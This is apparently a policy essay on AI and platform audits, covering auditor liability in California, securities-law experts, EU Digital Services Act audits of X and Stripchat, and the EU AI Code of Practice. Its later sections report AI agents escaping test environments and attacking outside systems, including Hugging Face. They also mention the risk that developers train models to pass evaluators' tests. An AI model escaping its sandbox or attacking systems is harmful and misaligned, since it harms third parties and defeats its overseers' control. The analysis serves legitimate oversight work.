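The warehouse must show that the developer was more likely than not careless. If the jury equates sound controls with reasonable care, the developer would win with the strict auditor's opinion, but the lax auditor's would hardly help. Both sides would therefore have reason to hire experts to argue over the auditor's quality, and outsiders might learn more about its false clean rate from the trial than from any published report. The figures are illustrative and assume that a strict auditor misses the faults that cause accidents no more often than other faults.

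Suppose the same developer's public chatbot tells a user to mix two cleaning products, and the resulting gas injures the user. The IVO never examined the chatbot's advice and would have been just as likely to give its opinion if that advice was dangerous, so the opinion shouldn't change the jury's view. The developer could still argue that SB 813 makes any qualifying audit relevant, since the rule does not mention scope. The user's lawyer could ask the judge to exclude the audit because it would mislead the jury more than inform it. California judges have the power to do this, and it seems appropriate here.

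The 2025 drafts might have treated the two lawsuits alike. According to the bill's digests, the developer's protection depended on whether the model was certified when the injury happened. The digests don't mention whether the certifier had examined the cause.

### When the developer sues its auditor

A developer usually has no complaint about a clean opinion until someone is harmed. If the developer in the example had to pay the warehouse $8 million, it might sue the IVO for failing to find the weakness. It would have to prove both that the IVO breached its contract or was professionally negligent and that a proper audit would have prevented the loss.

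The IVO would argue that the developer built the controls and knew more about them. A California jury can reduce damages in a negligence claim to reflect the developer's own fault, and the claim would probably fail if the developer's senior managers had hidden the weakness.

AB 1405 may make an auditor's carelessness somewhat easier to prove, because it requires registered auditors to follow widely recognized standards where suitable ones exist and to assign people who together have the necessary expertise. Under SB 813, failing to meet one of the bill's own standards does not by itself create liability.

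### When outsiders relied on the opinion

American courts have long been reluctant to let outsiders sue a careless auditor. In *Ultramares v. Touche* (1931), the accounting firm Touche, Niven & Co. had certified a rubber importer's balance sheet and supplied 32 signed copies, knowing that the company would show them to lenders. The balance sheet showed a net worth of about $1 million, but the company was insolvent. Ultramares, which had relied on the balance sheet when it lent the company money, lost that money and sued the accounting firm.

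New York's highest court held that the accountants were not liable to Ultramares for negligence. Chief Judge Benjamin Cardozo feared that a careless mistake would expose accountants to liability "for an indeterminate time to an indeterminate class". The court allowed a new trial on fraud, because accountants who certify something without genuinely believing it can be liable to people who are not their clients.

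California reached a similar position in *Bily v. Arthur Young* (1992). Arthur Young had given a clean opinion on Osborne Computer's 1982 accounts, which showed a small profit. Osborne went bankrupt in 1983, and investors sued Arthur Young. Their expert said the company had actually lost more than $3 million in 1982. The California Supreme Court held that an auditor generally owes a duty of care only to its client. Outsiders can sue for negligent misrepresentation if the auditor intended them, or a specific group they belonged to, to rely on the opinion in a particular kind of transaction. If the auditor commits fraud, anyone who could foreseeably have relied on the opinion can sue.

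The court reasoned that the client controls its own records, that professional investors can make their own inquiries or pay for their own audit, and that unlimited liability could make audits scarce. The concern about scarcity applies strongly to AI, because there are few auditors and one large judgment could bankrupt one. The argument that outsiders can protect themselves is much weaker for AI. A bank could perhaps insist that an auditor name it as an intended reader, but an ordinary user cannot commission an audit of a frontier model.

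*Bily* concerned lost money, and courts are more willing to protect people from physical injury. In *Hanberry v. Hearst* (1969), a California appeals court allowed a woman to sue the publisher of *Good Housekeeping* after she slipped in shoes that carried the magazine's seal of approval. The publisher had let its name be used to persuade shoppers to buy the shoes, though it had neither made nor sold them. An AI auditor that lets a developer display the auditor's name to consumers might be in a similar position.

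| Who sues over a careless clean opinion | Likely position in California |
|---|---|
| The developer that commissioned it | Can sue, subject to the contract and its own share of the blame |
| A customer that the auditor agreed could rely on it before buying | Can probably sue for negligent misrepresentation |
| A company that read a summary online and lost money | Probably cannot sue without proof of fraud |
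| A user who relied on the auditor's seal and was physically injured | May be able to sue, as in *Hanberry* |
| The warehouse, which never saw the opinion | Would have to show that the auditor had taken on a duty to protect others |

Under these rules, the auditor owes its greatest legal duty to the developer, the party that most wants a clean opinion. A developer can give some readers more legal protection by naming them in the contract. The auditor would probably charge more, but it would also have more reason to look hard for faults.

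### Experts in securities filings

Investors who buy newly issued shares have stronger rights. A company that registers shares for sale in the United States may rely on an expert in its registration statement, meaning an accountant, engineer, appraiser or other person whose profession gives authority to their statements. Section 7 of the Securities Act of 1933 requires the expert's written consent. The Securities and Exchange Commission also requires consent when a company quotes or summarizes an expert's report and presents it as the expert's.

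An expert who consents can be held liable under Section 11 of the Act for the part of the filing that rests on its work. If that part contains a materially false statement, buyers can sue the expert, generally without proving that they read the statement or that the expert was careless. The expert can avoid liability by proving that it investigated reasonably and had reasonable grounds to believe the statement. In *Ultramares*, by contrast, the lender could not recover even if it proved carelessness.

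An AI auditor would take a large risk for a modest fee, since the damages depend on how far the shares fall and how many the company sold. The company has a reason to want the auditor's consent, because directors and underwriters have a lighter duty to check statements that an expert has certified. But the commission's staff do not require consent if the company presents the conclusion as its own and mentions that it considered an outside report. It is also unclear whether AI auditing is established enough to count as a profession that gives authority to a statement.

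In its amended filing of November 10, Anthropic based its statement about accelerated progress on its own assessment, not on an outside opinion. METR had just published a similar conclusion, but publishing a study does not make METR liable as an expert unless it consents to the study's use in a filing. Investors can check whether any evaluator has accepted such liability for other safety claims in the "Experts" section of a registration statement and the consents in Exhibit 23. Anthropic's financial auditor has to consent to the use of its opinion, but that opinion covers only the accounts.

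### California sues OpenAI

Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI the same week that Newsom released the recommendations. CalMatters reports that Bonta wants to hold the company legally responsible for cyberattacks by its agents. According to ITPro, he described the attack on Hugging Face as one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control", and accused OpenAI of putting growth and rapid development ahead of safety. The state still has to prove these allegations.

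The state did not need an audit opinion to bring the case, and it can obtain evidence that outside assessors could not publish or never saw. METR and Redwood had to accept OpenAI's redactions. In a lawsuit, however, a court can order OpenAI to hand over relevant records even if they contain trade secrets, though the court may keep those records from the public.

A lawsuit begins after the harm, may take years and may end in a settlement that leaves the main facts undecided. An auditor who found the impossible tasks in ExploitGym in June could have warned OpenAI before the agents attacked anyone. SB 813 will not help either side in a lawsuit over the Hugging Face attack, because California had identified no audit standard in July 2026 and an audit that OpenAI commissioned now would provide little evidence of the controls it had at the time of the attack.

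## The European Union: audit opinions beside a regulator with its own powers

Illinois will not require its first audit of an AI developer until 2028, and California has yet to identify a standard for one. The European Union already has a public record of compulsory audits, although they cover online platforms, not AI models. Under the Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's law on online services, the largest platforms and search engines have published yearly audit opinions since 2024. The European Commission, the EU's executive, has also investigated some of these companies, so readers can occasionally compare an auditor's conclusion with the Commission's finding.

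### The rules for the audits

Article 37 of the DSA applies to platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Each must hire and pay an independent auditor at least once a year, give it access to relevant data and premises, and answer its questions. The auditor reaches a conclusion on each obligation and then gives an overall opinion.

The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/436* (2024) contains the detailed rules and allows three conclusions, whose definitions EURLexa reproduces. "Positive" means the auditor has reasonable assurance that the platform complied. "Positive with comments" also means it complied, but the auditor either has remarks on the benchmarks the platform set for itself or recommends improvements that do not affect the conclusion. "Negative" means it did not comply. A single negative conclusion makes the overall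 opinion negative. An auditor who cannot get enough evidence on an obligation gives no conclusion and explains why.

Besides a general ban on conflicts of interest, the DSA sets three specific limits on auditors:

- An audit firm may not sell the platform other services related to the audited matters in the 12 months before the audit or the 12 months after it.
- It may not audit the same platform under the Act for more than 10 years in a row.
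- Its fee may not depend on the result.

The first limit would stop a consultant from auditing controls it had recently helped build. The second is generous, since Gujarat's factories had to change auditors after three years. None of the three stops a platform from choosing a lenient auditor, which was the main weakness of Gujarat's old system.

The auditor's recommendations are not binding, but within a month of receiving an opinion that is not positive, the platform must report how it will carry out each one, or explain why it won't and what it will do instead. It must publish this reply and the audit report within three months of receiving the audit. It may remove confidential information from the public versions, but the Commission gets the full text. In Illinois, by contrast, officials have no right to see more of an audit report than the public does.

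### Who the auditors were and what they concluded

*What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?* (Albert, 2025) reports that three of the Big Four accounting firms (EY, Deloitte and KPMG) carried out 17 of the 19 audits in the first round. FTI Consulting audited X, formerly Twitter. In the second round, only X and the shopping site AliExpress changed auditors.

The overall opinions in the table come from *Navigating the next phase of the Digital Services Act audits* (2026), an article in the KPMG magazine Compact, and the figures on individual conclusions come from KPMG (2026).

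| | First round, 2024 | Second round, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Platforms and search engines with overall opinions | 19 | 21 |
| Overall opinion negative | 18 | 19 |
| Overall opinion better than negative | Wikipedia | Snapchat, Stripchat |
| Individual conclusions: positive | 72% | 79% |
| Individual conclusions: positive with comments | 17% | 15% |
| Individual conclusions: negative | 11% | 6% |

Readers learn very little from the overall opinion, because nearly every platform gets the same one. The conclusions on individual obligations are more useful, and KPMG describes their trend as steady improvement. But the three percentages add up to 100 in both years, so they seem to leave out obligations on which the auditor gave no conclusion. X's first auditor reached negative conclusions on three obligations that its second auditor did not judge. A change like that lowers the share of negative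 conclusions even if the platform has fixed nothing. KPMG also sells these audits, so it has an interest in reporting progress.

Albert read what all 19 first-round reports concluded about "systemic risks", such as the spread of illegal content or harm to elections. Platforms must assess and reduce these risks, a duty that is the DSA's closest counterpart to an AI developer's safety framework. Most auditors checked only whether the platform had documented a process. A platform must assess the risks of a major new feature before launching it. The auditors of AliExpress, Booking.com and Google Search, for example, recommended clearer policies on when to do this but did not say whether any feature already launched had needed an assessment. X was the only platform to receive a negative conclusion on systemic risk.

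Albert also found that auditors described their methods and evidence too vaguely for readers to follow. Even so, Tech Policy Press' *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act's First Risk Assessments* judged the audits more useful, on average, than the platforms' own risk assessments. This is a weak endorsement, but it suggests that a paid outsider can still add something.

### No conclusion where the Commission is investigating

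In the first round, the auditors of AliExpress, Facebook, Instagram and TikTok declined to give opinions on systemic risk because the Commission was investigating those platforms. They followed guidance from the European Contact Group, an industry coalition that includes EY, Deloitte, KPMG and BDO. The coalition argues that the Commission may hold important evidence that the auditor has not seen. Albert suspects that auditors also fear liability if the Commission later contradicts them. He cites the legal scholar Daniel Holznagel, who doubts that the DSA permits these disclaimers.

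The coalition's argument is weak. An auditor never has all the evidence, but can give an opinion on what it has and state what is missing. A disclaimer would be justified if the platform withheld records, but a Commission case does not reduce the auditors' access to the platform. The practice also removes opinions from the cases in which a regulator might later show whether the auditor was right. If all auditors followed the guidance, outsiders would have almost no way to estimate their false clean rate.

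### X's auditor and the Commission compared

FTI did not follow the guidance, so X provides a rare comparison. On December 5, 2025, the Commission fined X €120 million for breaking three DSA obligations, its first fine under the Act. The companies it held responsible included X.AI Holdings, the parent of both X and the AI developer xAI. The reasoning became public when a US congressional committee released the decision in January 2026. The Commission published the decision in May, according to MLex's *X’s EU digital services law fine decision published* (2026).

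FTI's report, available as X's *Independent Audit Article 37 of Regulation (EU) 2022/2065 (Digital Services Act)* (2024), covers the year to August 23, 2024. The table compares its conclusions with those in the European Commission's *Commission Decision of 5.12.2025* (2025) and with Fabbri's account of that decision in *What the EU’s X Decision Reveals About How the DSA Is Enforced* (2026).

| Obligation | X's auditor, August 2024 | The Commission, December 2025 |
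|---|---|---|
| Do not deceive users through the design of the service | Negative: X had no reliable process for spotting deceptive designs | Breach: X gave paying users a "verified" checkmark without properly verifying who they were |
| Keep a searchable public repository of advertisements | Positive on its contents; positive with comments on access and on removed ads | Breach: the search tool was slow and limited, the software interface did not work and many ads were missing |
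| Give researchers access to public data | Positive | Breach: X had no dedicated application process at first, then rejected nearly all applicants |

The auditor and the Commission agreed that X had failed its obligation on deceptive design, but they found different faults. FTI's tests of the interface found nothing obviously deceptive, and its discussion of this obligation does not mention the checkmark. FTI recommended staff education, focus groups and a step-by-step process for finding manipulative designs, which would not have required X to stop selling checkmarks.

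FTI and the Commission disagreed about the repository partly because they tested different things. FTI ran searches and checked that each result contained the required details. This method cannot detect an ad that the search fails to return. A French research institute, ISC-PIF, started instead with ads that 151 users in France had been shown. It drew 250 at random and found only 58% of them in the repository. Its study appeared in May 2024, more than three months before FTI finished. An auditor could have run a better version of the same test by drawing ads from X's internal records. *Doing Audits Right?* (2025) discusses how sampling could be used in DSA audits more generally.

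FTI's conclusions were also more favorable than its findings. The DSA requires platforms to let other software query the repository through an API. FTI could not get X's API to work and had no reasonable assurance about that part of the obligation, but still concluded that X complied overall. On removed ads, FTI wrote that it must find X's approach "non-compliant based on fact", but gave a conclusion of "positive with comments".

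The gap is widest on researchers' access. Fabbri reports that X approved no application through its new form before January 26, 2024, and had rejected 95.8% of applications by May. Both dates fall within the year for which FTI gave X a positive conclusion.

FTI had good reason to look closely at these obligations, because the Commission had issued preliminary findings against X on all three on July 12, 2024, six weeks before the audit ended. FTI reported that X's claims of commercial or legal privilege reduced the evidence in some areas, and that FTI cut back its tests of deceptive design because the X staff it needed were unavailable.

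A court may yet overturn the Commission's findings. The Official Journal of the European Union (2026) summarizes what appears to be a court challenge to the fine, in which X argues that the Commission misinterpreted the ban on deceptive design and relied on evidence it had not disclosed. Meanwhile, X has had to act on the decision, and in July 2026 the Commission accepted X's plan to improve transparency and researchers' access, according to the European Commission's *Commission accepts X’s action plan to comply with Digital Services Act* (2026).

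### How X replaced its auditor

X did not carry out FTI's recommendations on systemic risk. Albert reports that X cited the Commission's investigation, uncertainty about the rules, and the chance that the Commission would disagree with FTI. X then hired BDO, which follows the coalition's guidance.

BDO's *X's Digital Services Act (DSA) Report* (2025) gives no conclusion on 10 provisions under investigation, including all those for which the Commission fined X a few months later, and no negative conclusion on anything else. BDO still called its overall opinion "negative", explaining that it would have been "positive with comments" if not for the 10 provisions it could not test. In financial auditing, a missing conclusion like this would lead to a qualified opinion or a disclaimer, not an adverse opinion. X had now received negative opinions two years in a row, but a reader could not tell from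 the overall opinions alone that only the first auditor had found breaches.

Changing auditors is legal, and regular changes can protect independence. But X replaced an auditor that had criticized it with BDO, whose professional body had already advised against judging the disputed obligations. X has to publish BDO's opinion, but BDO accepts responsibility for it only to X unless it agrees otherwise in writing.

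### A platform with a clean audit

Stripchat, a pornographic webcam site, received the only fully positive overall opinion of the second round. The Commission had opened formal proceedings against it in May 2025 over the protection of minors. The decision on X also lists Stripchat among the companies the Commission had questioned in its work on advertising repositories.

| Subject | Stripchat's auditor | The Commission |
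|---|---|---|
| Protection of minors | Positive, as part of a fully positive opinion | Suspected a breach and opened proceedings |
| Advertising repository | Positive, to the extent that the obligation applied | Asked for information |

The regulator had suspicions and questions despite the auditor's fully positive opinion, but these do not show that the auditor was wrong.

Some cases end without a finding to compare with an audit opinion. The Commission also investigated TikTok's advertising repository, but it accepted binding promises of improvement from TikTok on the day it fined X (BEUC, *DSA enforcement decision against X and TikTok commitments good news for consumers*, 2025). Such a settlement governs a company's future conduct without establishing that it broke the law.

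If the Commission was right about X, FTI passed two of three unsound claims, a false clean rate of 67%. With only three cases, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 9% to 99%, so the figure is a nearly worthless estimate for DSA auditors in general. The Commission also chose which obligations to investigate and had no reason to confirm the positive conclusions that were deserved. The comparison supports only the narrower claim that FTI, the most critical auditor of the first round, still passed two obligations on which outsiders without its access had found serious faults.

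### External evaluators under the AI Code of Practice

The EU has no equivalent of the Article 37 audit for AI developers. Its AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft. A developer can show that it meets these duties by following the voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which the Commission published in July 2025. Anthropic and OpenAI have signed it.

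The Code's safety chapter calls for independent external evaluators, in addition to the developer, to test a model for each systemic risk before the model goes on the EU market. The evaluators need expertise in the risk, experience in testing models and good information security. The developer has to give them adequate access, time and information. It may not store or analyze their test inputs and results without permission, which makes it harder to train a model to pass the tests.

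Under one of two exceptions, a developer does not need outside evaluators for a risk if the new model is at least as safe as one that has already been through the full assessment. This avoids repeating expensive tests after every minor update. But the developer makes the comparison itself, partly with quick tests, and if those tests miss a new ability, nobody outside will look for it.

The other exception applies when a developer cannot find qualified evaluators despite an early search, for example through a public call lasting 20 working days. The developer must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. Because evaluators are scarce, a developer might well use this exception in good faith. The exception also gives developers little reason to help the field grow.

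Developers send the evaluators' reports to the Commission's AI Office, or explain to it why they used no evaluators. After release, they must also give some independent evaluators free access to the model, unless the model counts as similarly safe.

The Code therefore calls for model testing, but not for an opinion on whether the developer followed its safety framework or whether the framework is adequate. The AI Office has to judge both questions itself. This division of labor seems reasonable if the office has enough skilled staff, because it keeps a reviewer chosen by the company from having the power to declare the company compliant.

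### The Commission's powers and its inquiry into Anthropic and OpenAI

Since August 2, 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act against developers of general-purpose models. It can demand documents, and it can evaluate a model itself if those documents are not enough to judge compliance or if it needs to investigate a systemic risk. For an evaluation, it may require access through an API or other technical means, including to source code. It may also appoint outside experts, who must be independent of AI providers. If it finds a serious problem, it can require the developer to reduce the risk, restrict the model or withdraw it from the market.

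The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a developer with $50 billion in revenue, that would be $1.5 billion, compared with the $1 million limit in Illinois for a first violation.

The Commission has begun to use these powers. In October it asked Anthropic and OpenAI for information about incidents in which their AI agents had left test environments and attacked other organizations' systems. One was the attack on Hugging Face that METR and Redwood investigated for OpenAI. Anthropic disclosed three others. KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic après les piratages des agents*, a French news report, traces these three to a mistake by Irregular, a company helping Anthropic test Claude. Irregular's setup was supposed to simulate the internet but gave the model access to the real one. Outside testers can therefore cause incidents,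 so their controls need checking too.

The Commission sent each company two requests and received replies on November 24. *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*, from the Italian site Punto Informatico, reported that the questions also covered external evaluation. In early December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings that month or possibly in January. A Commission spokesperson said only that it had sent requests and was assessing the replies.

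The companies may argue that the Act does not apply, because it exempts some research and testing before a model goes on the market. A Commission official told reporters that the rules do not cover the test phase, but do apply once a model escapes and affects the EU market, as happened with Hugging Face. People familiar with the plans told Bloomberg that the incidents could also count as a failure to assess the risks of internal research. Either reading would extend the Act to the period before release, when outsiders know least about a model. If the companies defeat both readings, the Commission will have little power over internal models like the one behind most of the agents that attacked Hugging Face.

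### Evidence, substitute or shield

A regulator with its own powers can use an audit opinion as evidence or rely on it instead of doing its own work. The company may try to use a good opinion to defend itself. All three happened with the audits under the Digital Services Act (DSA).

X cited its auditor's positive conclusion in defense of its advertising repository. The Commission replied that audits exist to inform its supervision, and that it need not accept an audit's outcome "at face-value". In the same passage, it used FTI's failed attempt to query the API as evidence against X. It later quoted FTI's complaint that the search results were too hard for an average user to work with.

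When a company chooses and pays its auditor, a regulator should give more weight to the faults the auditor reports than to its praise, even though this may look like picking the parts of the audit that suit the regulator's case. Such an auditor has more reason to overlook a fault than to invent one.

Audits work best as evidence when the law fixes their scope. X could not ask FTI to leave out the API, because the DSA requires a conclusion on every obligation. But OpenAI helped set the scope of METR and Redwood's report on the Hugging Face attack. The Commission can therefore learn a lot from the report about how the agents behaved, but it will have to investigate OpenAI's safeguards itself.

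The DSA audits have become a substitute for Commission investigations, mostly without being designed as one. BDO's report on X lists 75 obligations, and the Commission was formally investigating the company over 10 of them. For the other 65, the audit may be the only systematic outside check. If each of the 21 second-round audits covered as many, auditors would be responsible for almost 1,600 obligations a year, far more than the Commission could investigate. Auditors now tend to withdraw once the Commission opens a case, so the two rarely examine the same obligation.

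Relying on auditors in this way would be safer if the Commission rechecked a random sample of positive conclusions, as in Gujarat. That would also produce the first real estimate of how often DSA auditors' positive conclusions are wrong. The Commission currently concentrates on suspected breaches, which makes sense for enforcement but leaves most positive conclusions unexamined.

The Commission refused a request for a platform's risk assessment partly because an audit of the platform was still under way. The European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, was not convinced that protecting the audit justified a general presumption against disclosure.

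AI developers have a somewhat better chance than X of using outside reviews to defend themselves. A developer may rely on the Code of Practice, which includes external evaluation, to show that it complies with the AI Act. The Commission must also take commitments under the Code into account when it sets a fine. A good external evaluation could help a developer, but the Commission can still test the model and reach its own conclusion. In Illinois, the audit clause gives the Attorney General no comparable power to test a model, so a weak auditor's clean opinion is more likely to go unchallenged.
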